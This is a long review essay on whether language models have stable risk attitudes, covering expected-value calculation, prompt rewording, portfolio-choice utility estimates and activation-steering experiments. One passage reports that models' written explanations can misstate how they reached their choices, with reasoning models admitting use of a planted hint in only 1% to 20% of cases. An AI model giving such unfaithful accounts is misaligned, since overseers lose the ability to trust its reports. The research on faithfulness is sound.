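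Other researchers have done two partial checks. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on 90 rounds of choices between a gamble and a sure amount, with 30 sessions for each model. The newer the model, the less random its choices. Loss aversion also fell, until GPT-4.1 gave losses the same weight as gains, or less. But the risk aversion parameter didn't change significantly between versions. This shows that models' choices can become less random without a measurable change in risk aversion. All four models came before GPT-5, so the result doesn't contradict the large change that followed.

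The second check, in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, covers newer models. GPT-4o mini gambled in 83% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and in 54% when it had the lower one. The corresponding rates were 99% and 3% for GPT-5.2 and 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly erred by being too cautious.

### Four recent models

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the full set of rewordings on four recent models, but left out the reasoning condition because reasoning can't be turned off in several of them. The table gives the results in tokens. The first row gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same, and the other rows give the largest difference between versions.

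| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural rewordings (80%) | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentences (80%) | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

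All of these numbers measure spread, and Opus 5 has the highest in every row, so it is the least stable of the four. The sentence mentioned earlier, in which the paper claims the reverse, also conflicts with a later passage that describes the other three as almost perfectly stable.

Random variation doesn't explain the results for Opus 5. Single runs had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, so the standard error of the mean over 50 runs is 0.312 / √50, or about 0.04 tokens. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by more than thirty times that standard error.

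Opus 5 fits the hypothesis in one way, because it is less stable than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash and was less risk neutral in the other token tests. Its results also show that not all newer models move towards calculating expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues take them as a sign that greater scale doesn't inevitably make models risk neutral.

### Signs of calculation

If the older models were unstable because they sometimes failed to calculate, formats that make calculation easier should bring them closer to risk neutrality. Two formats did this for early OpenAI models, which were closer to risk neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together than when they saw them one at a time, and when they explained their reasoning than when they gave only an answer. These differences shrank in later generations.

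The result for reasoning is the stronger of the two, but the sure amounts run from 5 to 15, so the middle of the list, 10, is also the gamble's expected value. A model that sees the whole list and switches near the middle will look risk neutral even if it calculates nothing. Researchers could rule this out with an off-centre list, for example from 2 to 12, where switching in the middle would put the certainty equivalent at about 7.

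The way models switch from the gamble to the sure amount also suggests a calculation. People usually switch gradually, choosing sometimes one and sometimes the other near their switching point. In these tests, most of the recent models went from nearly always gambling to nearly always taking the sure amount within a single step, as they would if they were comparing two numbers. However, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several of the conditions.

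Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide independent evidence in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and separated reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems, from conversational ones. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. The reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options or described the payoffs as losses instead of gains.

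Some open models come in two versions, one trained for mathematical reasoning and one for conversation. The reasoning versions were much closer to the payoff maximiser, and this held for a 7-billion-parameter model as well as for larger ones. Ge and colleagues conclude that mathematical training is probably the main difference. This supports the expected-value hypothesis and may explain the trend.

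They also found that most conversational models moved closer to expected value when they had to justify their choice in one sentence, but often moved away again when the prompt asked for a mathematical justification. This fits the view less well, because it suggests that asking a model to calculate doesn't always lead it to choose by the result. The test also can't rule out a mild risk attitude, because it used only three pairs of gambles. GPT-5.1's choices fit expected value, but they also fit, almost perfectly, an error-free chooser that is slightly risk-averse, with an exponent of 0.87 (where 1 is risk neutral).

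### What the models wrote

The text the models wrote when they chose is the most direct evidence about the mechanism. Mikaelson and colleagues paired an older and a newer model from each of seven families, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 5. They compared each model's choices in 21 conditions, made up of token gambles and realistic scenarios, with its choices in plain gambles of the same size and spread. The added context shifted the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable conditions and the newer models' choices in 43 of 141. Against the trend, the newer Llama and GLM models were more cautious than the older ones in the plain gambles.

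The researchers then collected all 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those in which it had chosen the higher. The replies came from the realistic scenarios and from a token gamble with money attached. Two language models from other developers classified the explanations without being shown which model had written them. The researchers accepted a category only if the two classifiers agreed substantially more often than chance, and a third model settled the remaining disagreements.

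The results don't support the simplest version of the hypothesis, that older models deviated from expected value because they couldn't calculate it. Most of the older models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which they chose against it. Arithmetic errors explained at most 5% of any model's deviations, except in the GLM family, where they explained up to 11%. More often, the model calculated the expected value correctly but based its choice on the story instead. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 all did this more often than their successors.

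Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from older to newer models in all seven families, including from 35% to 93% in the GPT family. On this evidence, the change between generations was in how much weight the models gave to the result of the calculation.

The GPT family is a partial exception, which matters because the fifteen-model trend comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o gave an expected value in only 54% of its replies, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6, so some of the improvement may come from doing the calculation more often. The explanations also come from different tests than the rewordings. They help show why a scenario affects newer models less, but they are not direct evidence of why the order of the options stopped mattering.

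A model's explanation may also misreport how it reached its choice. When a model states an expected value of 10 and picks the gamble, it might be justifying a choice it would have made anyway. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Researchers test whether explanations are faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In earlier work cited by *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged using the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. In a separate evaluation of 12 open models, the share of reasoning rated faithful ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

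Researchers could check whether a model's stated calculation affects its choice by editing its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a Claude model's reasoning short, put mistakes into it or paraphrased it, to see whether the answer changed. Here, researchers could change "expected value 10" to "expected value 7" in the model's reasoning and offer it 8 sure tokens as the alternative. If it took the sure amount, the stated calculation would be partly determining its choice.

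### Rules other than expected value

The hypothesis predicts that a model is less stable wherever it departs from expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with realistic scenarios in which models were often risk averse, and the results only partly supported the prediction.

Choices were unstable in scenarios where the bad outcome was only a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In three purpose-built cases, changes to the prompt moved the switching point by 15% to 24% of the range of sure amounts. In some scenarios, most of the movement came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the number. In the other group of scenarios, the low number triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. These choices were just as far from expected value but hardly moved, shifting by 1% to 6% of the range across three matched cases.

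For example, suppose a regulator seizes any bank whose reserves fall below 4, and the gamble is a coin flip between reserves of 2 and 12, with an expected value of 7. A model that refuses to risk a seizure will take any sure amount of 4 or more over the gamble, so its switching point will stay close to 4 however the researcher words the question.

The researchers therefore now suggest that a model is stable when the scenario lets it apply a single rule, which need not be expected value. When the prompt doesn't make clear whether to maximise the number or hold back, the model chooses anew each time, and small changes in wording can change its choice.

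This is plausible, but six cases are few, and the bank example doesn't require a second rule. Suppose a seizure costs as much as 10 units of reserves. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × (2 − 10) + 0.5 × 12 = 2, which is less than any sure amount of 4 or more. A sure amount below 4 guarantees a seizure, so the gamble is better. A model that maximises expected value and includes this cost therefore also switches at 4. The threshold cases may show only that the models included a consequence that the researchers' expected value calculation leaves out.

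The revised account also needs a way to identify the rule before the test. Otherwise any stable pattern could be called a rule after the fact, just as any inconsistency could be called a situational pattern. A fixed rule can also amount to a risk attitude. For example, a model that always took the sure amount when it was at least 80% of the expected value, and otherwise gambled, would have a risk premium of 20% and a perfectly stable risk attitude. The remaining dispute is over how widely a model applies its rule.

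### How far the rule extends

A model that always maximises expected value is easy to predict. It is the chooser with an r of zero in the earlier worked example, who invests all $10 and pays no more than the expected loss for insurance. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched just below the expected value in all sixteen plain dollar gambles of one test. The gambles had average payoffs from $4 to $200 and included both narrow and wide spreads. Predicting these choices doesn't require knowing whether a formula or a disposition produced them.

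The prediction is less secure outside such gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious when the stakes were much higher, even though the prompt included the expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that near-perfect stability on one gamble isn't enough to show that a model maximises expected value in general.

The rule also doesn't specify which quantity to average. In one of their scenarios, a pension fund manager chooses between a fund with a fixed annual return and one with an even chance of 12% or 2% a year for ten years. The average return is 7%. But the average final value is 0.5 × 1.12^10 + 0.5 × 1.02^10 ≈ 2.16 times the starting amount, equivalent to a steady return of about 8%. A risk-neutral model should switch funds at a fixed return of 7% if it averages returns and about 8% if it averages final wealth. Some replies by GPT-5.6 averaged final wealth.

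Calculation gives a unique answer only after the model has decided what to calculate, as two replies by Claude Opus 5 to this scenario show. The fixed return was 5% in both. In one reply, the model chose the safe fund and argued that it was better for an investor with an r of about 5. In the other, it chose the risky fund and argued that even with an r of 10 it was worth 5.9% a year. That figure is correct for a single year. But if the investor is locked in for ten years and cares about final wealth, the risky fund is worth only about 3.7% a year at an r of 5 and 2.8% at an r of 10, so both investors should take the safe fund.

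Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which a model has to count before it can work out an average. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the payoff maximiser. Most of the open reasoning models moved much further from it, though they had followed it closely when the prompt stated the odds. Their apparent risk neutrality depended on being given the probabilities, as one would expect if they were applying a formula rather than acting on a settled attitude to risk.

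The tasks that Sun and colleagues used give the model no payoffs or probabilities to multiply, so expected-value calculation can't explain why five of the six models kept the same order of caution across all three tasks.

Some models don't base their choices on the numbers alone, even when the probabilities are stated. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that all seven models it covers gave different advice on high-stakes decisions depending on whether the same odds were described as gains or losses. The average shift was the same size when the researchers replaced their templates with conversational wording. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse in a portfolio task and that the models' preferences changed with the prompt. They inferred those preferences from the models'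 internal scores for each option, which may differ from what the models would choose after a longer written calculation.

Finally, every gamble in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues has even odds. A 1% chance of 1,000 tokens also has an expected value of 10, so a model that maximises expected value should prefer it to 9 sure tokens. A model that ignores very unlikely outcomes would take the 9, but the two models could make identical choices on every coin flip. Ge and colleagues did use uneven odds, but in only three pairs of gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that small chances of an extreme gain or a disaster matter most for safety, and they leave those cases to future work.

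## The view that the question shapes the preference

A third view applies the idea of constructed preferences to language models. On this view, a model often has no preference until a question calls for one, so a different question can produce a different preference. By contrast, a general attitude to risk, or a habit of calculating expected value, would exist before anyone asked the model anything. Paul Slovic gave the constructed-preference account of people in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and the Basel–Berlin researchers also favour it for people.

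The account could apply to a language model, which computes each answer afresh from the entire prompt, including the order of the options and the letters that label them. This process need not involve a stored attitude to risk. But the model's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next and could make it equally cautious whatever the wording of the question, so researchers have to test whether they do.

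### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence in people is the preference reversals mentioned earlier, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 both pay $8 on average. When choosing between gambles like these, many people prefer the first. But they set a higher minimum selling price for the second, say $9 against $7 for the first.

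No single risk attitude fits these answers. Because the two gambles have the same average payoff, choosing the first implies risk aversion, or an r above zero. Pricing the first at $7 also implies risk aversion, with an r of about 0.37, but pricing the second at $9 implies slight risk seeking, with an r of about −0.08. Random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, but most reversals go this way, with people choosing the first gamble and pricing the second higher.

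Reversals violate the procedural invariance that standard decision theory assumes. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic argue that reversals occur because people give prizes more weight when naming a price, since both are amounts of money, but rely on the feature they consider most important when choosing.

Answers can also be unstable for other reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about the human judgments that developers use to train models, distinguishes constructed preferences from two other cases. People who construct a preference weigh considerations that the situation makes relevant. Others may have no view on the matter, or may respond to features that shouldn't count, such as wording and order. The paper warns that random utility models, which treat each choice as a preference plus random error,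 don't distinguish these cases. The most detailed study of models' risk preferences uses a random utility model, so this limitation applies to its results.

### Reading a preference from one letter

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of both portfolios and ended with "I choose Option", so the model only had to add a letter.

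A model's probability for each letter comes from a score. At a temperature of 1, the scores s determine the odds of the two letters:

P(A) / P(B) = e^(s_A − s_B).

If the scores are equal, the model picks each letter equally often. If A's score is higher by 1, the model picks A about 2.7 times as often as B.

Economists have long used the same formula for people. In a random utility model, each option's utility includes a random error, and a person picks the option with the highest total. Under one common assumption about the errors, this gives exactly the odds above. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but anyone can read the scores of a language model with open internals. Buchanan and Foster treat those scores as utilities.

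The match with the formula is a mathematical identity. It holds for any scores at all, including those of a model that always answers "A", so it isn't evidence that a model has preferences. Buchanan and Foster test that separately. They also assume a particular form for the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A positive β means risk aversion. The gap between the two scores should then be κ × (V_A − V_B), where κ measures how strongly a difference in utility affects the scores.

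To recover β, they fit the score gap to the difference in μ and the difference in μ² + σ² across 680 pairs of portfolios. The first slope is κ and the second is −κβ, so β is the negative of the second divided by the first. They showed each pair in both orders and combined the two gaps to cancel any fixed preference for one position. This method works for the seven open models. For the five closed models, they sampled 20 answers to each of 400 pairs in both orders and estimated the same two slopes from the choices.

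Consider a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier one returns 5 percentage points more, but its μ² + σ² is 1,000 instead of 125, so the two are equally good when β is 5 / 875, or about 0.0057. The estimates of β run from 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Eight of the models have a β below 0.0057 and should therefore lean towards the riskier portfolio, while four should lean towards the safer one.

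The scale κ determines how strongly the models favor one portfolio over the other. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemma 4 have similar values of β, 0.0048 and 0.0045. But κ is 0.16 for Llama and 1.48 for Gemma, so the formula predicts that Llama will pick the riskier portfolio 53% of the time and Gemma 84%.

When returns are small and the portfolio is all the investor owns, this utility function behaves like constant relative risk aversion with an r of about 200β. The twelve models therefore have an r between about 0.6 and 2.3, well above the 0.13 in the earlier worked example, which used Claude Opus 5's answers about tokens. No model appears in both sets of results, so the difference could come from the models or from the tests.

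### Firm rankings and unstable odds

Buchanan and Foster then checked whether the choices behave as preferences should. Their main tests each give a score from 0 to 1:

- monotonicity, where the model favours a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk;
- transitivity, where a model that favours X over Y and Y over Z also favours X over Z;
- reflexivity, where the model gives equal probability to two identical portfolios;
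- independence of irrelevant alternatives, where adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others doesn't change the odds between those two.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity. The table gives the other results, from the most to the least risk averse.

| Model | β | Scale κ | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
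| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.482 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
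| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.003 | 0.632 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |

Transitivity was high for nearly every model. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reflexivity was much weaker. A score near zero means the model almost always gave the same letter when both portfolios were identical.

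Buchanan and Foster agree that choosing by position has no economic cost when the options are the same. It becomes a problem if it also decides choices between different portfolios. They counted how often the seven open models picked the same position in both orders of a pair. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and in those cases position decided whether the model looked cautious or bold. It also happened in 42% of pairs that were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility.

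The independence test is more informative, since it concerns two different portfolios. Suppose a model picks the riskier portfolio 60% of the time and the safer one 40%. If a third portfolio is added with a 3% return and a standard deviation of 35%, which is worse than both, and it attracts 10% of the answers, the other two should get 54% and 36%, which keeps their odds at 3 to 2. Suppose instead that the riskier one gets 36% and the safer one 54%. Adding the worse portfolio has then changed the model's slight preference for the riskier portfolio into a slight preference for the safer one. The odds have changed by a factor of 2.25, and the index is 2 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.62, close to GPT-4o mini's score of 0.586.

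The same change matters much less when the initial preference is strong. If the odds of the model picking the riskier portfolio are 99 to 1, dividing them by 2.25 leaves 44 to 1, so the model still picks it about 98% of the time. The paper's interpretation is that a model's ordering of the portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preference isn't, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is close to indifferent.

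The independence scores are a poor guide to which model is most easily swayed. The score depends on the change in the odds, and a model with a large κ turns even a small change in utility into a large change in odds. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means its odds changed by a factor of about 15. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by its κ gives a change in utility worth about 1.8 percentage points of return. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, 0.920, but the same calculation gives about 4.2 points. Both figures are rough because they come from average scores. Llama scores well mostly because the numbers in the question barely affect its answers. Buchanan and Foster also found that scores fell as κ rose in three copies of Llama 3.1 8B that they had retrained to have the same β. The score was 0.948 at a κ of 1, 0.857 at 2 and 0.496 at 4.

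### Rewording the question

Buchanan and Foster also varied the wording of the prompt for the seven open models. One version was compact and listed the figures like a table, and another used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". β often changed, even though the portfolios stayed the same.

| Model | Original wording | Compact | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
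| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Llama 3.1 8B's r goes from about 1.8 to 0.03 and then to 1.2. An investor with an r of 1.8 needs a lot of extra return to accept more risk, while one with an r of 0.03 is practically risk neutral. The r of Gemma 4, which responds most strongly to the figures, hardly changes.

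The order of the models also changes with the wording. Kendall's tau is 0.24 between the original and compact wordings, 0.43 between the original and neutral ones, and 0.05 between the compact and neutral ones. Much of this disagreement comes from Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B. Without them, the original and compact wordings rank the other five models identically, but each has a tau of only 0.4 with the neutral wording.

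These shifts aren't sampling noise, because the researchers read the scores directly and a given prompt always produces the same ones. β also depends little on which portfolios the researchers picked. When they replaced their chosen pairs with a random selection, β changed most for Ministral, from 0.0114 to 0.0100. The formula explained 48% to 71% of the variation in score gaps for the random pairs, compared with 89% to 98% for the chosen pairs. The chosen pairs were mostly extreme ones that make β easier to estimate, and a model's choices between more ordinary portfolios follow the formula less closely.

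Studies of other preferences disagree about how much wording matters. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked options similarly across seven languages and variations in syntax. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that estimates of what models would pay for particular features varied widely across paraphrases of the question.

*PriceBench* (2026), which tests models that make bookings for customers, comes closest to Buchanan and Foster's reading. It gave six models four versions of its prompt, including one that let them reason first. The prompt format changed how sharply a model chose and the dollar amounts implied by its choices, but not the direction of its preferences.

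### Whether deliberation fixes the problem

Defenders of stable preferences can object to the choice of models. Buchanan and Foster included only models that answer without reasoning first. Six of the seven open models have 31 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A model that must answer in one letter can't write out a calculation, and Buchanan and Foster compare such answers to fast, intuitive human judgment. They say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons.

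Reasoning didn't help much in the four small models tested with it. When the models explained themselves before answering, κ rose in all four, so their choices became more decisive. The position bias also grew, even relative to κ. In Llama 3.1 8B, listing a portfolio first had roughly the same effect as adding 14 points to its return, up from about 4 without reasoning. Qwen3-8B switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second. Reasoning also cut β by nearly half in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and raised it by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B.

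But all four models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and asking a small model to explain itself is different from training a model to reason. The reasoning models in the study by Ge and colleagues gave nearly the same answers in either order. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four frontier models in detail with reworded questions, and the results barely changed for three of them.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, found something similar on Holt and Laury's list. They gave ten models the list's ten choices 35 times under each of several assigned identities, such as a man, a woman, a finance minister or a survivor of a national disaster. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini stayed close to risk neutral, and the model's explanation was that the riskier lottery has the higher expected value from the fifth row on. Other models were far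 less steady, and DeepSeek-chat became risk seeking when told to be highly cautious.

The objection defeats any claim that all models behave like the twelve in the portfolio study, but it is weaker as a defence of a stable risk attitude. The steadiest results come from gambles with stated odds, where a model can answer by calculating an average. A portfolio also has an obvious number to maximise, its expected return, but none of the twelve models simply maximised it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is neither small nor old, yet it scored zero on reflexivity and 0.503 on independence. Greater capability may not change the direction of a preference either. *PriceBench* found that, across 18 models, more capable ones chose more decisively, but capability had no significant relationship with how much they were willing to pay.

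These results don't show how a frontier reasoning model would choose in the portfolio task. If it always took the higher return, β would be zero under every wording, and the expected-value view would explain the result better than the other two views. If it traded return against risk and the tradeoff changed with the prompt, the constructed-preference view would apply to the newest models too.

### One model, several standard tests

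Rewording a portfolio question tests whether the answer changes with the wording. The broader original claim about preference reversals was that choosing, pricing and rating produce different preferences. The natural test is to give the same model several standard tasks, convert each answer to a range for r, and check whether the ranges overlap, as Holzmeister and Stefan did with their students. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this.

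Ouyang and colleagues came closest to comparing r across tests, but they didn't convert the results of their five tests to r. Such a comparison could reveal gaps like the one calculated earlier for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose choice of lottery implied a much higher r than its bet, though that is only one, older model.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in two ways. On a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use, all six came out as "average" in risk tolerance. The researchers then had the models choose between random pairs of lotteries and fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices. Constant relative risk aversion fitted best for only two models. The best function for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of its new choices, where guessing would get about half. Models that looked alike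 on the questionnaire therefore chose quite differently among lotteries, and for some of them reporting any risk-aversion coefficient r would be misleading.

Llama 3.1 8B appears in several of these studies, which allows a rough comparison. It scored as average on the questionnaire. On Holt and Laury's list, Mazyaki and colleagues found it close to the human average under most descriptions, which means mild risk aversion, although it also gave 138 unusable answers. On the portfolio task, its r is about 1.8, but only 0.03 with the compact wording. The gap between the lottery result and the higher portfolio result fits the constructed-preference view, which predicts different attitudes in different tests. But rewording the portfolio task changes the result at least as much as switching from lotteries to portfolios, so it may be more accurate to say that this model has no settled attitude to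 these gambles.

The form of the answer can also create or remove agreement between tests. *Mind the Gap* (2026) ranked the values of 24 models in two ways, by what they endorsed in the abstract and by what they chose in concrete scenarios. When models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, the two rankings agreed much better, because weak preferences dropped out. When they could give neutral answers in the scenarios, many models often did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The study isn't about risk, but risk tests also differ in whether they allow indifference. Holt and Laury's list forces a choice in every row, while the investment question accepts any amount.

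A good study would keep the model and its settings fixed and ask it to choose between gambles, price each gamble, complete Holt and Laury's list and answer the investment question, with several wordings of each test. Comparing the wordings would show how much r varies within a test, and only larger differences between tests would count as an effect of the test. If models have a general risk attitude, the ranges for r should overlap across tests and lie away from zero. If they calculate expected value, r should be near zero in every test. If they construct their preferences as people do, they should choose the gamble with the likelier win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

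## Whether changing risk-taking in one test changes it in another

If one attitude to risk underlies all of a model's answers, making the model take more risks in one test should also make it take more risks in the others. Changing a single model and comparing its answers before and after is a better way to check this than comparing the rankings of different models.

Researchers have changed models' risk-taking in two ways. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations (the numbers it computes to produce each word) as it answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its parameters.

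If a model has a general risk attitude, changing its choices between gambles should also change its answers to questionnaires and its play in games. If it calculates expected value, fine-tuning can teach it a different formula, which should carry over to new questions with stated odds and payoffs but not to questions without them, such as one about sunbathing. If it constructs a preference for each question, the change should be smaller the less the new test resembles the old one.

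### What models say and what they do

A questionnaire takes much less effort to run than a set of games or realistic scenarios, so it matters whether a model's self-report predicts its behaviour. In people, self-reports predict behaviour only weakly, as the Basel–Berlin data showed.

Kocielnik and colleagues review earlier studies of models that had similar results. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and others gave models personas in the prompt. The personas changed how much self-regulation the models reported but not how many cards they turned over in the Columbia Card Task. A later study asked models what they intended to do in a specific task. Their answers agreed weakly with their behavior when both came in one conversation, but the agreement disappeared when the researchers used separate conversations. Agreement within a conversation could arise simply because the model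 reads its earlier answer and acts to match it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, compared questionnaires with choices on a larger scale. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, five of which are the DOSPERT domains. Each scenario offers two sensible ways to act, one of them higher on the pattern, and the researchers counted how often a model chose that one. They tested open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. A model's questionnaire score differed from that rate by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of cases.

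These gaps are hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. For example, a model might rate itself 4 out of 7 on every financial item, which converts to 50%. If it slightly but consistently prefers the safe option, it may pick that option in every scenario and score 0%. The gap is then 50 points, even though the model's answers don't contradict each other. The average also covers all 20 patterns, most of which have nothing to do with risk. It would be better to check whether models that report more risk-taking also choose risky options more often.

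The scenarios gave repeatable results. When Liu and colleagues split them in half, the profiles from the two halves correlated at 0.93 on average. But the profile depended on the model's role. Profiles from scenarios in which the model decided for itself correlated at only about 0.63 with those from scenarios in which it carried out a task.

### Nine ways to make a model bolder

None of this explains why self-report and behaviour differ. The gap might come from the prompts, since a questionnaire and a game put a model in different situations. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore applied the same internal change in both situations to each of four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral 3 8B).

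At each of several middle layers of the network, and at every token, they replaced the activations h with

h + α × σ × v,

where v is the steering direction scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along that direction, and α is the dose. They ran every test with α at 1 and again at −1, and took the difference between the two results as the effect.

They measured four outcomes. In the card task, they told the model how many of the 32 cards were loss cards and how much it could win or lose on each card, then asked how many it would turn over. In the balloon task, they asked how many pumps it would make. The two questionnaires were DOSPERT and a 44-item personality inventory that measures the Big Five traits and never mentions risk. They derived a risk score from the inventory using a 2005 finding that people who take more risks tend to score higher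 on extraversion and openness and lower on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

They built the directions in nine ways, mostly by subtracting a model's average activations in a cautious condition from those in a bold one. The nine fall into four groups:

- two used instructions about the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", or a statement that the model intends to follow a gain-seeking strategy;
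- two used the model's own choices, by comparing its activations on card boards where it would turn over many cards with those on boards where it would turn over few (and did the same for the balloon task);
- three used descriptions of people who take risks, such as someone who puts much of their income in a volatile stock;
- two used Big Five descriptions, with the bold version open, outgoing and careless, and no mention of risk.

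Adding any direction, even a random one, disturbs a model somewhat, so the researchers also steered each model with eight random directions and measured how much the results varied. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random result. They repeated each test under 20 conditions that varied the persona, layer and version of the direction.

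### Two outputs that move separately

The table gives the median effects, in standard deviations of the random results. The last column shows how much of the behavioural effect remained after a check for surface cues, which I describe below.

| Source of the direction | Effect on the games | Effect on the questionnaires | Behavioural effect left without surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) | 32% |
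| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 | 74% |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 | no effect to test |
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 | no effect to test |

The directions built from descriptions of people changed the models' questionnaire answers but had little effect on their behaviour in the games. The effect on behaviour passed the threshold in none of the 40 combinations of five methods, four models and two games, while the effect on questionnaire answers passed it in 31 of 40. Raising the dose as far as 8 didn't change the overall pattern. A few combinations passed at higher doses, but in some of them behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Qwen, for instance, became more cautious in the card task when the researchers steered it towards risk.

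Directions built from the models' own choices had the opposite effect, changing behaviour in all 16 combinations but having little effect on self-report. But a direction built from one game had only 7% as much effect in the other game as a direction built for that game. One direction from the balloon task raised the log-odds of choosing more than half the possible pumps by 1.63, but raised the log-odds of turning over more than half the cards by only 0.03. If a model made each of these choices 40% of the time, the rates would rise to about 77% for pumps and 41% for cards.

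The way the researchers built these directions weakens this evidence against a general attitude, which would otherwise be strong because both games involve choosing how far to push for a reward. They compared boards on which the model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few. Cautious and bold players both turn over more cards when there are fewer loss cards, so the direction may represent how favourable a board looks rather than how willing the model is to take risks. There is no reason to expect a direction for favourable boards to carry over to balloons. A cleaner comparison would hold the board fixed and contrast the times the model chose more cards with the times it chose fewer.

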